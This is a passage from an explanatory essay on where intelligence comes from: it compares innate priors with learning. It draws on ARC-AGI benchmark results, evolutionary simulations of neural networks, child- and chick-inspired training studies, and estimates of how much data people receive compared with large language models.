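EMPA's designers knew what kind of games it would face, but Chollet, who defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, designed the ARC puzzles so that each would have its own rule. A solver usually sees two to four pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Solvers usually get two guesses, and a guess is correct only if every cell is right.

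In one puzzle, light blue lines divide each grid into nine boxes. In the finished grids, the middle box is magenta, the top red, the bottom blue, the left yellow and the right green, while the corners stay black. The lines are in different places each time, so copying an earlier answer doesn't work. A person who sees the boxes as objects and notices that each box's colour depends on its position can solve it quickly.

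The ARC puzzles use no language and are meant to require only abilities on Spelke's list of core knowledge, such as recognising objects, counting and basic geometry. But the list is a hypothesis about infants, and the people who solve the puzzles are mostly adults who have seen plenty of diagrams, so their success shows that they have these priors but not that they were born with them.

People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the original set, ARC-AGI-1. AI systems, however, scored below 20% on the set until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field.

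### Small systems with little outside data

OpenAI's o3, a language model trained on internet data, scored 87.5% on one set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in late 2024. Several much smaller systems have since done surprisingly well with little data beyond the puzzles.

| System | Parameters | Training data | Main built-in assumptions | Score on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | Only the puzzle it is solving | Symmetries; operations on rows, columns and directions; a preference for short descriptions | 20% |
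| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | ARC puzzles and 160 similar ones, with 1,000 altered versions of each example | Symmetries, taught by the altered versions; repeated revision of an answer | 44.6% |
| Vision ARC | 18 million | 400 ARC puzzles with 1,000 extra examples each, then the puzzle it is solving | Two-dimensional layout; patterns that keep their meaning when they move or change size | 54.5% |

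CompressARC is a practical relative of Solomonoff induction. Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, start with a random network for every puzzle and train it to reproduce all the known grids from as short a description as possible. The quantity that training reduces is roughly

cost = bits in the network's input + bits needed to correct its output on the known grids

The training objective doesn't include the missing answer, but the network still has to fill in that grid, and a short description that captures the rule will usually fill it in correctly. In the puzzle with nine boxes, the network was copying the light blue lines after 50 training steps. After 350 steps, the boxes on the four sides had the right colours. By the end, the network's input held little more than the positions of the lines and a table matching colours to directions, which is essentially the rule.

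CompressARC has no pretraining and only 20 minutes to learn each puzzle, but it has strong priors. Its design treats a puzzle the same way when it is rotated, flipped or has its colours swapped, and includes operations such as shifting a pattern by one cell. An ordinary image network, also trained on one puzzle at a time, solved only 0.75% of the evaluation puzzles. Liao and Gu used ARC's training puzzles to help them design these features, though the network itself never saw those puzzles. They were therefore acting as the outer loop, fitting the network's priors to ARC.

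*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only two layers that revises a proposed answer over up to 16 rounds. It learns about symmetry from altered copies of the examples, with colours swapped or grids rotated, flipped or shifted. A larger network that answered in one go solved only 21% of the puzzles.

Her experiments also show how much the best bias depends on the task. One version of the network uses the attention mechanism found in language models, which lets each cell draw on different cells depending on what they contain. Another version replaces attention with fixed connections between positions.

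| Task | With attention | With fixed connections |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 74.7% | 87.4% |
| Mazes | 85.3% | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 44.6% | 29.6% |

This is the kind of trade-off that Wolpert's sum over functions implies, and here it occurs among three tasks that all use small grids.

*ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu et al., 2025) measured how much visual priors help a network solve ARC puzzles. A network that read each grid as a line of symbols scored 26.8%. Adding visual priors raised the score to 54.5%. The network now represented each cell's position in two dimensions, processed small patches instead of single cells, and trained on puzzles that had been shifted or enlarged. With the same visual design but no training on other puzzles, it scored 26.4%, so removing either the visual priors or the earlier training roughly halved the score. Several networks combined reached 60.4%, about the same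 as the reported human average of 60.2%.

These systems can solve many ARC puzzles without training on internet data, but this doesn't show that a general inference engine can solve them without priors, because people chose the symmetries, operations and practice examples. The number of parameters and puzzles doesn't measure most of that help.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a harder test, made of small games in which the player doesn't know the rules or the goal. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, lets the games rely only on priors about objects, geometry, simple physics and agents that pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols such as keys, so players can't use much of the knowledge that plain blocks made useless in Dubey and colleagues' experiment.

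The foundation reports that people can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level on their first encounter with it. The 100% therefore does not mean that every person can solve every game. Most attempts lasted less than ten minutes.

Scores depend on how many actions a player needs. For each level that an AI system finishes, it gets

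score = (human baseline actions / AI actions)²

up to a limit slightly above human level. A system that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25%, and later levels count for more. Because the testers stop a system after about five times the human number of actions, any level it finishes earns at least about 4%. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, so it can hardly have finished any levels beyond the easy opening ones. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that two later models scored 0.43% and 0.18%.

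By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own context management. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The other harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

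The same model scored 62.7% and 99.9%, so the difference comes from what it could retain while playing, not from its priors. OpenAI (2026) had already reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that similar settings tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra still scored 96.7% with the provider's harness and reasoning effort set to none. Better memory helped more than extra reasoning did, which fits Cantlon and Piantadosi's argument that a little more capacity can bring new rules within reach.

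People can also give a model useful strategies through a harness, but those strategies may not carry over to other games. Researchers at Duke University designed a harness around three of the public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation's official scores exclude results from harnesses that people have designed for the benchmark, because those results partly measure the designers' intelligence.

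### Priors learned in pretraining

When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, it argued that AI models' reasoning depends on how much they know about a subject, whereas human reasoning does not. Dubey and colleagues' results count against this contrast, since their players took over ten times as long when they couldn't use what they knew. Astra's scores also count against it, if the games were really new to the model.

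The tasks may not have been entirely new to the models. Google's Gemini 3 used the correct ARC colour codes while solving an earlier ARC puzzle, although its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the codes. The ARC Prize Foundation took this as strong evidence that the model's training data included a lot of ARC material. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation kept 110 of the 135 games private and made them different from the public ones, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised them. But a developer could still train a model on thousands of similar invented games, and no one could tell from the score alone.

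Even without such practice, the score couldn't separate Astra's inference engine from its priors. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions from the moment a game starts, just as the teenage driver's 20 hours start with her first lesson. The count therefore leaves out everything the model learned in pretraining and everything the human testers inherited or learned beforehand.

Astra's success suggests that a machine can learn the necessary priors from data, without anyone writing them in. According to ARC Prize, the model described each game's mechanics as logical rules and developed its own shorthand for keeping track of them. That resembles EMPA's method, except that EMPA's designers supplied the language for the rules. So evolution is probably not the only possible source of such priors. But it could still be the source of people's priors, especially since people who already had them produced much of the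 data that language models learn from.

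## Neural networks with an inherited start, and networks with only a child's data

Researchers can also use simulations to study where people's priors came from. They can let simulated evolution shape a network before it starts to learn, or they can start with no inherited knowledge and train the network only on what a child or a chick might see and hear. If the simulation succeeds, it shows that an ability can develop that way, but not that it does in living things. A failure shows even less, because a slightly different network might have succeeded.

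### How learning can guide evolution

Natural selection has difficulty with combinations of genetic changes that are useless until all of them are present. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, showed how learning can help. In their simulation, an organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, and only one arrangement of them helps it to reproduce. Each connection has its own gene, which comes in three versions. Version 1 includes the connection, version 0 leaves it out, and version ? creates a switch that the organism can set during its life. The organism tries random settings of its switches until it finds the right arrangement, if it ever does.

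Without switches, there are 2²⁰ possible networks, or about a million. An organism with 19 correct genes does no better than one with none, so selection can't favor organisms that are only partly correct. Now suppose an organism gets 1,000 tries, and all its genes that aren't switches are correct.

| Genes left as switches | Average number of tries needed | Chance of success within 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
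| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 62% |
| 5 | 32 | Almost 100% |
| 2 | 4 | Almost 100% |

An organism with ten correct genes now has a large advantage over one with five, although neither has the good network at birth. A single wrong gene still makes success impossible. But if each gene has a 50% chance of starting as a switch, a 25% chance of being correct and a 25% chance of being wrong, about one organism in 315 has no wrong genes (a probability of (3/4)²⁰). An organism with 13 switches, about the average for this group, has an 11% chance of success, which is enough for selection to begin.

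Nothing that an organism learns enters its genes. Houghton (2024) explains in *Cooperation as well as learning* that learning still helps evolution by giving value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. It offers a way around calculations like Worden's for merge, in which 24 bits of new brain design had to arrive at once. If people could learn the missing part, fewer than 24 bits would already have been useful.

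Learning also helps a good combination survive mating. If an organism with all 20 correct genes mates with a very different partner, their offspring will almost certainly lack some of those genes. Without learning, these offspring are no better off than any others, but if they have switches in place of the missing genes, they can still find the good network by learning.

Hinton and Nowlan found very little selection for making the last few connections innate, because an organism with only a few connections left to learn finds the right settings almost immediately. Evolution may therefore leave some connections to be learned even in a world that never changes.

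They also point out that the organism must be able to recognise the good network when it finds it, and that this ability has to evolve first. Some traits that are innate today may therefore have begun as goals that ancestors had to learn how to reach. This fits Marblestone's emphasis on reward functions, since a goal could evolve long before an innate way of reaching it.

Hinton and Nowlan's example is deliberately extreme. *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, a 1990 paper, notes that their organisms search at random and don't really learn. A better learning procedure would strengthen the effect, but it matters only for abilities that selection could not easily build step by step. Hinton and Nowlan acknowledge that nobody knows how common such abilities are.

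### When innate skill doesn't catch up

Le (2026), in *Relocating Nonlinearity*, usually found the opposite of the gradual shift from learned to innate skills that the previous simulation might suggest. Le evolved short computer programs and passed each program's output to a learner, a standard machine-learning method that had to turn this output into the right answer. Le trained a new learner for every program in every generation, and no program inherited anything that a learner had found.

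One task was parity, where each input is 1 or −1 and the answer depends on whether the number of −1s is even or odd. A program working alone has to multiply the inputs. A program with a flexible learner only has to add them, because the sum determines the answer. With four inputs, the sum can be −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, and the learner can memorise which of these values mean "even".

Evolution and learning worked far better together than separately. With six inputs, evolution alone failed in all 30 runs. A random forest, a learner that combines many decision trees, got 11% of new cases right when it worked directly from the inputs. When evolution supplied programs for the random forest, 19 of 30 runs got every new case right.

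Le then compared the programs' innate skill, meaning their accuracy without a learner, with their accuracy after learning. Innate skill caught up with accuracy after learning in only 4 of 63 combinations of problem and method, and three of those four had no learner, so innate skill was their only skill. In 44 combinations, the gap between the two grew. On four-input parity with a random forest, accuracy after learning rose from 71% to 100% over 100 generations, while innate skill fell from 71% to 39%.

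Learning can hide genetic differences from selection. If two programs both give perfect answers after learning, selection does not favor the one that was better beforehand. Le cites Giles Mayley's 1996 argument that learned skills become innate only when the fitness penalty for learning is large enough to outweigh this effect. Le's programs had no such penalty, because only their final accuracy counted. Hinton and Nowlan's organisms did better if they needed fewer tries, so selection favored those that started closer to the answer.

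Having to learn skills after birth is also much less of a disadvantage for a child with parents to look after it than for a colt. By this reasoning, selection favored finished skills at birth less strongly in people than in colts, and favored the ability to learn more strongly. Neither simulation can show how large the difference is.

### A small network that generates a large one

Hinton and Nowlan gave every connection its own gene, but the human genome is far too small for that. Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a much smaller set of instructions could still produce a network with innate skill. In their algorithm, a small network replaces the genome and generates the connections of a large one. Each neuron in the large network has a binary label that represents the chemical markers on a real neuron. The small network receives the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the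 connection between them.

The algorithm alternates between training the two networks:

1. Train the large network briefly on its task.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the large network's connection strengths from the neurons' labels.
3. Use the small network to generate a complete new set of connection strengths for the large network.
4. Go back to the first step, starting from the new strengths.

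The small network can't store every connection, so it has to encode patterns in them. For handwritten digits, the large network had 636,010 parameters, and the researchers repeated the cycle 500 times. They then tested the large network straight after the small network had generated it.

| Parameters in the small network | Compression | Digits correct before further training |
|---|---|---|
| No small network, random start | None | 10% |
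| 613 | 1,038-fold | About 80% |
| 1,353 | 470-fold | 91% |
| 1,973 | 322-fold | 94% |

Full training without compression reached about 98%. At the usual 32 bits per parameter, the version with 1,973 parameters would fit into about 8 kilobytes, so a useful innate skill can have a short description. When the researchers shuffled the generated strengths among the connections, the network started at chance. Its skill therefore depended on which neurons were strongly connected to each other, not just on the mix of strong and weak connections.

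When the researchers used the digit network as the inherited start for learning to recognise pictures of clothing, it learned slightly more slowly than a random network. They suspect the small network had captured only the details of digits, because digits are so simple.

The results were better with a harder task. They took a nine-layer network that classified colour photographs of things like cats and aeroplanes, and compressed it by a factor of 92. The compressed network started at 76% accuracy, compared with 89% after full training. They then trained it to read house numbers. It needed about one pass through the pictures to learn this, which was as good as starting from the uncompressed network, while a random network needed about 20.

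The benefit came from the early layers, which tend to detect simple features. When the networks inherited only the first two layers, the compressed version learned house numbers faster than the uncompressed one. Inheriting only the last two layers made learning slower than it was from a random start. This supports Zador's suggestion that a small genome can be an advantage. It also suggests that evolved priors are more likely to help with unfamiliar problems if they are fairly general.

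Compression had a similar effect on a simulated cheetah. Ordinary networks often learned to move by tumbling or sliding on their backs, but the compressed networks ran normally from the start. The compressed networks also adapted sooner when gravity increased by half, although they had only about a fifth as many parameters as the originals.

The compressed networks inherited knowledge but not a better ability to learn. On the photographs, they began with more skill but then improved at the same rate as an ordinary network that had reached the same level.

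Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is also an unrealistic model of evolution. What the large network learns in its lifetime goes directly into the next version of the small one, which doesn't happen in animals. Both networks also learn by gradient descent, which adjusts every connection in the direction that reduces errors and is more efficient than natural selection. The experiment shows that compact instructions for a skilled network can exist, but not that natural selection could produce them.

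The human genome would also have to compress the cortex at least 160,000-fold, much more than any of these networks. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that the smallest possible generating network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so a brain a thousand times larger needs only about ten more binary digits in each neuron's label. But that network might be too small to encode anything useful.

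Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, combined this approach with copying, which is how genomes often grow. They trained a module of 20 to 80 neurons on a simple memory task, then added identical copies to handle increasingly long sequences. The connections inside each copy stayed fixed, so only the links between modules and the final outputs needed training.

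When the researchers trained these links directly, each additional module of 80 neurons added 6,400 parameters, but when a small network generated the links, the number of trained parameters stayed almost constant as the task got longer. The generated links were also very similar from one module to the next, much like the repeated circuits of the cortex. Networks with small modules tolerated more random damage to their links if a small network had generated them. Hamidi and colleagues also used gradient descent instead of evolution, so their work has the same main limitation.

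### Networks that inherit only a readiness to learn

Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, simulated the evolution of neural networks without letting offspring inherit what their parents learned. Each network inherits its starting connection strengths, trains, and gets a score for how well it performs afterward. The best networks become parents, and their offspring inherit the strengths the parents had *before* training, with small random changes. Selection therefore favors networks that learn well, whether or not they have any skill before training.

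After 2,000 generations, the networks could balance a pole on a moving platform for only about five of a possible 1,000 time steps, no better than untrained networks. In another task, networks had to learn the attributes of various plants and animals. After 4,000 generations, they still couldn't do this without further training, but they needed only 148 rounds of it, compared with 1,597 for networks that hadn't evolved.

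Shuvaev and colleagues found the reverse. Their compressed networks inherited skill but learned no faster, while these networks inherited no visible skill and learned ten times as fast. If both effects occur in animals, tests of newborns could miss much of what evolution contributed.

The journal eLife published the paper with two reviews, and both reviewers questioned whether selection caused the improvement. One wanted a comparison with networks that repeatedly got a little training and some random changes, but no selection. The other suspected that evolution had merely made the network respond very differently to every item, which would turn a structured problem into a much easier one without giving the network knowledge about plants and animals.

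Random changes alone might even produce this effect. Over thousands of generations, they could make the connections stronger overall, and the strength of a network's initial connections can greatly affect how it learns. A run with randomly chosen parents would help test this.

The reviewers also noted that earlier methods were very similar, that the result probably depends on how much training each generation gets, and that the networks evolved on the same task they later had to learn. Unlike this simulation, real evolution prepares animals for many tasks and can't pass on every connection strength. So the speed-up, though interesting, is weak evidence about what natural selection did for people.

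### Patterns with no knowledge of the world

A prior can be useful without containing any facts. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained language models on abstract patterns from cellular automata before giving them any text. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change together at each step, according to a rule about each cell's neighbours. The grids were 12 by 12, with ten possible states per cell. Each sequence of grids followed its own rule, set by a small network with random connections. The researchers kept only sequences that a standard file-compression program couldn't shrink to less than half their size.

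To predict the next grid, a model has to work out the rule from the earlier ones. The sequences contain no words, objects or facts. Before training the model on text, the researchers also discarded the parts that deal with particular symbols, so it couldn't carry over anything about them.

After 164 million tokens (small units of data) of these patterns, the models learned from web text, mathematics and computer code about 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast. Their final perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about what comes next, was 4–6% lower. The patterns worked better than an extra stage of ordinary text, even when that stage was ten times as long. Improvements in reasoning were smaller. For example, the share of school mathematics problems solved within 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

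The networks presumably carried over a tendency to look for a hidden rule in whatever came before. In the two-part model, this tendency belongs with the inference engine, and it resembles what a Solomonoff inductor does. If evolution gave people this kind of prior, psychologists wouldn't find it by testing babies on objects or numbers.

Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, questioned how much the patterns help. When they repeated the experiment with the original settings, the patterns improved perplexity by 5.4%. They then changed how widely the starting values for the model's tokens vary. This improved both models, but it helped the one without patterns more, and the gap between them closed. The result makes Patel's suggestion that evolution found good hyperparameters look more plausible, since a single setting did as much as a whole stage of training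 and takes very little information to specify.

In tests where every method used the same amount of computation, training partly on patterns never led to better predictions of text than training only on text. Even when only 100 million tokens of text were available, training repeatedly on the same text worked better. The models also gradually lost what they had learned from the patterns.

But equal computation is the wrong comparison for evolution, because a child doesn't have to repeat its ancestors' learning. When the patterns were added without reducing the text training, they still helped with 50 million or 100 million tokens of text, even with the better settings. By a billion tokens, the advantage had gone. A Bayesian learner behaves similarly, because a prior matters most when data are scarce. Stern and colleagues chose the two smaller amounts because they are close to estimates of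 how much language people learn from. An abstract prior could therefore matter to a child even if it makes almost no difference to a large language model.

The effect on large models is still uncertain. In Lee and colleagues' experiments on one collection of web text, larger models benefited more, up to 3 billion parameters. Stern and colleagues' largest model had 881 million parameters.

### Through the eyes of a child and a chick

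Other researchers leave out the outer loop and test how much a network can learn from the experience of one young animal. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues reported training a network on video from a camera that one child wore on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They used 61 hours of video, about 1% of the time he was awake, along with transcripts of what people said. The network had to learn which pictures went with which words.

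The researchers tested the network by giving it a word and four pictures from the recordings. It picked the right picture about 62% of the time, while guessing would give 25%. With unfamiliar pictures of single objects on a plain background, its accuracy was only about 35%. So a network can begin to connect words to things without any innate knowledge of objects or language, although this one's grasp of most words was weak.

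The network had some help that the child didn't. It received written words, so it never had to find them in a stream of sound, and it could go through the same recordings many times. The recordings may also contain traces of the child's evolved priors, even though the network started without evolved knowledge. The child decided where to point the camera, and a child who finds faces and hands interesting will film a lot of them. Adults then named the things he was looking at.

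A chick's learning is easier to imitate because researchers can control what the chick sees as it grows up. In 2023, Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood trained transformers on the views a chick would have in a virtual copy of a rearing chamber containing a single object. Transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about images than convolutional networks. The training taught them to respond similarly to images that appeared close together in time. The transformers learned to recognise the object from unfamiliar angles, as real chicks do.

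The transformers had no built-in knowledge of solid objects, but they were trained on the assumption that things seen within a fraction of a second of each other are usually the same thing. The same assumption would be useful for sounds. The chicks' inductive bias might therefore be a general learning procedure, which could let them generalise to new angles without special knowledge of how objects turn. But the researchers used labelled pictures to train a simple classifier that read out the networks' answers, while a chick walks towards the object. The simulation also doesn't explain why a chick is attached to the object.

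### Learning physics from video

In 2025, Quentin Garrido and colleagues tested whether a network could learn expectations about objects that Spelke attributes to core knowledge. They used V-JEPA, a network from Meta that learns by predicting missing parts of videos. It predicts a more abstract description of each part instead of the exact colour of every pixel, and it also has to learn how to produce these descriptions.

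The test was like the drawbridge experiment with five-month-olds. The network was shown pairs of videos, one with a possible event and one with an impossible event, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. The researchers measured surprise by how wrong the network's predictions were. On one set of videos, V-JEPA's prediction error was higher for the impossible event 98% of the time (chance would be 50%). On two other sets, the figures were only 62% and 66%. Networks that predicted pixels did little better than chance.

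Versions of V-JEPA trained on only about a week's worth of different videos still beat chance. A two-month-old has had more time than that to look around, about 580 hours. Garrido and colleagues argue that core knowledge of physics may not need to be innate. Their result shows that learning is a possible source of this knowledge, but not that babies learn it this way. V-JEPA could be trained on the same videos many times, and people had chosen what to film. It also did worse on some events in which objects interact, such as collisions.

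The difference between V-JEPA and the networks that predicted pixels is just as important, because it shows that a learner can benefit from a well-chosen learning goal without innate knowledge of objects. Evolution could have specified a similar goal, as Patel and Marblestone suggest, and left the rest to be learned from experience.

### Language from 100 million words

Language is a harder case because human evolution had relatively little time to build priors for it, yet every healthy child who has people to talk to learns a language. Since 2023, the BabyLM Challenge has invited people to train language models on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. The text includes transcribed conversations, children's books and film subtitles.

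Many of the tests check grammar, for example whether a model gives a higher probability to "the dogs near the gate are barking" than to "the dogs near the gate is barking". On the 2023 tests, the winning entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Many teams tried to imitate childhood by starting with easy text before moving on to harder text, but this rarely helped. In 2024, the best entry combined predicting the next word with filling in missing words. No entry trained on pictures as well as text beat the organisers' own models.

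A learner with no built-in grammar can acquire a lot of grammar from roughly as many words as a child hears, as these networks did. This is a problem for the claim that only innate grammar can explain how children learn it. But the networks received text already divided into words, and most of the successful ones read it many times. The organisers found that models trained with more computation generally did better. For 2025 they limited training to ten passes through the text, which is still far more repetition than children get. The tests also covered only a small part of what a ten-year-old can do with language.

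### Testing AI models for core knowledge

Much larger models have had trouble with things that seem obvious to small children. In 2025, Yijiang Li and colleagues tested 230 multimodal models, which process pictures and text, on 12 abilities that psychologists associate with core knowledge or early childhood. The models generally did worse on abilities that appear early in childhood, such as understanding that hidden objects still exist, than on those that appear later. The larger models among them were much better at the later abilities but little or no better at some of the early ones.

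The researchers also changed some questions so that the familiar answer became wrong. Many models apparently relied on shortcuts instead of understanding the situation. One would expect this if core knowledge is innate in people and rarely stated in text, since nobody needs to write down that a cup still exists when it is behind a box. But babies could also learn this by watching and handling things, and people would have just as little reason to write it down.

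Those models are now old, and Astra has since done well on ARC-AGI-3's games, which rely on similar priors, so the failures don't show that a network needs innate core knowledge. Garrido and colleagues found that multimodal language models scored close to chance on the same physics videos that V-JEPA handled well, even though V-JEPA had learned from far less data. For this kind of knowledge, what a network learns from and what it is trained to predict can matter more than how much data it gets.

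## The data gap between people and large AI models

The networks in the BabyLM Challenge learned a lot of grammar from 100 million words, but companies train the largest language models on at least 100,000 times as much text. People might need less text because they are better at inference or have better priors. They might also get data that a word count leaves out.

### Counting words

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, from June 2026, Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood. He compares this with the tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens that the largest models train on, and calls the difference "close to a million fold".

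Eighteen years of 16 waking hours a day is about 105,000 hours, which at 2,000 words an hour comes to 210 million words. Patel treats words as tokens, but English text has about 1.3 tokens per word, so the total should be nearer 270 million tokens. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty about how much data the models are trained on. If a person gets 200 million tokens, a model trained on 10 trillion gets 50,000 times as much, and one trained on 200 trillion gets a million times as much. Developers of leading open models have reported using up to 40 trillion, which is 200,000 times as much. Patel's ratio of a million therefore requires a model trained on an amount towards the top of his range.

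His figure of 2,000 words an hour may be too high for small children. It comes to nearly 12 million words a year, while recordings suggest that children under four hear a few million a year from adults. A lower count would widen the gap between people and AI models.

### Counting what the senses take in

Patel accepts that people also learn from what they see and feel, and estimates that counting this would bring their total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. A total of 10 to 100 billion is 26 to 260 tokens per waking second. Against 40 trillion tokens, the ratio falls to between 400 and 4,000.

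The LessWrong essay that compared driving lessons to fine-tuning counts bits instead. It starts from LeCun's estimate that a child has received over a million gigabytes of visual data by age four, which he calculated by multiplying two million optic nerve fibres by ten bytes per second and 16,000 waking hours. The essayist replaces the ten bytes with ten *bits*, based on recordings from guinea pig retinas, and allows for the overlap between what the two eyes see. By age 12, a child's eyes would then have sent the brain about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits. Forty trillion tokens of text, at about four bits each, contain a fifteenth of that.

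| What is counted | Person | Model | Who gets more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words by adulthood | 200 million words | 40 trillion tokens | The model, by 200,000 times |
| All the senses by adulthood, in Patel's tokens | 10–100 billion tokens | 40 trillion tokens | The model, by 400 to 4,000 times |
| Output of the eyes by age 12, in bits | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits | The child, by 15 times |

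The count of bits includes much repetition. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern calls the raw bit rate of the senses meaningless because most of what they take in is predictable, as when someone sits looking at a screen. The retina removes some of this repetition before sending signals to the brain, but a child may still look at the same desk for hours. In a comment under the LessWrong essay, Byrnes adds that a fair comparison would also count the pictures that many large models train on.

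The right ratio depends on how much of a person's sensory input contributes to general intelligence. People who grow up without most of that input provide some evidence.

### People who grow up blind or deafblind

Byrnes wants comparisons like these to include blind and deafblind people, whose general intelligence is about normal despite the missing data. He estimates that sight and hearing together supply more than 99.5% of the brain's sensory data. If so, a deafblind child gets at most about 1.2 × 10¹³ bits by age 12, and the model again gets more data, at least 13 times as much. The essayist guesses that the other senses together might supply as much data as sight, in which case a blind child would still get far more than the model. Byrnes acknowledges that people disagree about how to calculate these amounts.

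Patel extends the same argument to language. He says that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far less than 200 million words, yet have full general intelligence. He cites no study for this, and a deaf child whose parents sign may well see as much language as a hearing child hears. A real shortage of language can matter, as it did for the first signers in Nicaragua, who had trouble predicting what someone with a mistaken belief would do. Gwern makes the narrower claim that deafness and blindness harm people's language but often leave their fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, normal.

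The evidence from blind people is good reason to doubt that the volume of sensory data makes people intelligent, but weaker reason to think that people could do without such data. A blind child can learn by touch that objects are solid and stay where she puts them, and this may take very little data. She also has whatever evolution gave her, so her success could come from good priors or from good general reasoning.

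### A gap with several causes

The LessWrong essayist argues that most of the gap disappears in fairer comparisons. He attributes the gap to a mix of causes whose importance varies from case to case, but doesn't estimate how much each contributes.

One cause is that people bring priors to a new task, as Dubey and colleagues' players did, while many of the networks in these comparisons start from random connections. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, learned from about 18 years' worth of human games and then about 13,300 years of play against itself. A person can become competitive in under a year, but a beginner already knows what a map, a building and an enemy are. Models that start with rich knowledge can also learn quickly. For example, a language model can often pick up a new notation from a single example, or use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading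 the manual once.

The essayist also thinks that the brain uses model-based reinforcement learning, in which a learner builds a model of its surroundings and practises or plans inside it. After the equivalent of two hours' play on each of 26 Atari games, a program of this kind called EfficientZero V2 beat the human score on 15. But on Private Eye, where rewards are rare, it scored 100 and people scored about 70,000. Another program, Dreamer 4, learned to find diamonds in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, without any practice in the game. It did much better than earlier programs that used 100 times as much data. According to the essayist, developers haven't yet applied this approach to language models in any general way, partly because real answers in mathematics and programming are easy to check.

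Developers have also had little reason to make do with less data, because new text was easy to get. In one method they have not used, a model learns to write one document from another on a related topic, then writes new documents to expand the whole collection. Models trained on the expanded collection got up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much original text would have brought.

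Inborn reward functions, especially curiosity, may help too. Agent57, a program with built-in rewards for novelty, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in an Atari benchmark, but only after far more play than any person gets. The result is therefore stronger evidence that curiosity helps a learner explore than that it reduces the amount of data a learner needs.

Finally, the brain has about 150 trillion synapses, perhaps 15 times as many as the largest models have parameters. The difference is much greater for the networks that run in self-driving cars. A recent Tesla computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each, and the brain has nearly 5,000 times as many synapses. A small network can partly make up for its size with more data, so these networks may need so much driving data partly because the hardware limits their size.

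Gwern doubts that the brain has a better rule for adjusting its connections than AI models do. Researchers have proposed many rules that real neurons could follow, but Gwern says none has outperformed backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how each connection in an artificial neural network should change.

Even if this explanation is correct, priors are only part of it, because learning to plan inside a model of the world, getting more out of each example, and having a larger network all belong to the inference engine.

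### Byrnes on imagined practice

Byrnes agrees that 30 hours of driving lessons and Waymo's training data aren't comparable, but he objects to leaving imagined practice out of the count. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and other board games, played about 40 million games against itself. Even if it had needed only 100 of them to learn the rules and could have imagined the rest, Byrnes would still consider the 40 million an important fact about how AlphaZero learns.

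People can imagine things too, but someone replaying a memory or a chess game pays little attention to anything else. Imagined practice therefore mostly replaces sensory data rather than adding to it. Byrnes applies the same reasoning to a model that reads a text four times. Such methods help developers who are short of data, but he thinks they are largely irrelevant to how people learn from so little.

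His reasoning applies less well to sleep, when the brain also replays experience and has little sensory input to miss. Even if the brain replayed experience for eight hours a night at ten times normal speed, that would add only five times the day's waking experience. A commenter suggested that unconscious simulation might run several orders of magnitude faster than real life, which Byrnes finds implausible.

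People also choose what to learn and get feedback on their own mistakes, while a model in pretraining is trained on whatever data comes next. In theory, choosing the right examples can save an enormous amount of data. Gwern doubts this explains much of the gap, since children will watch the same video hundreds of times and often explore a new game almost at random.

### Sutskever's argument from recent skills

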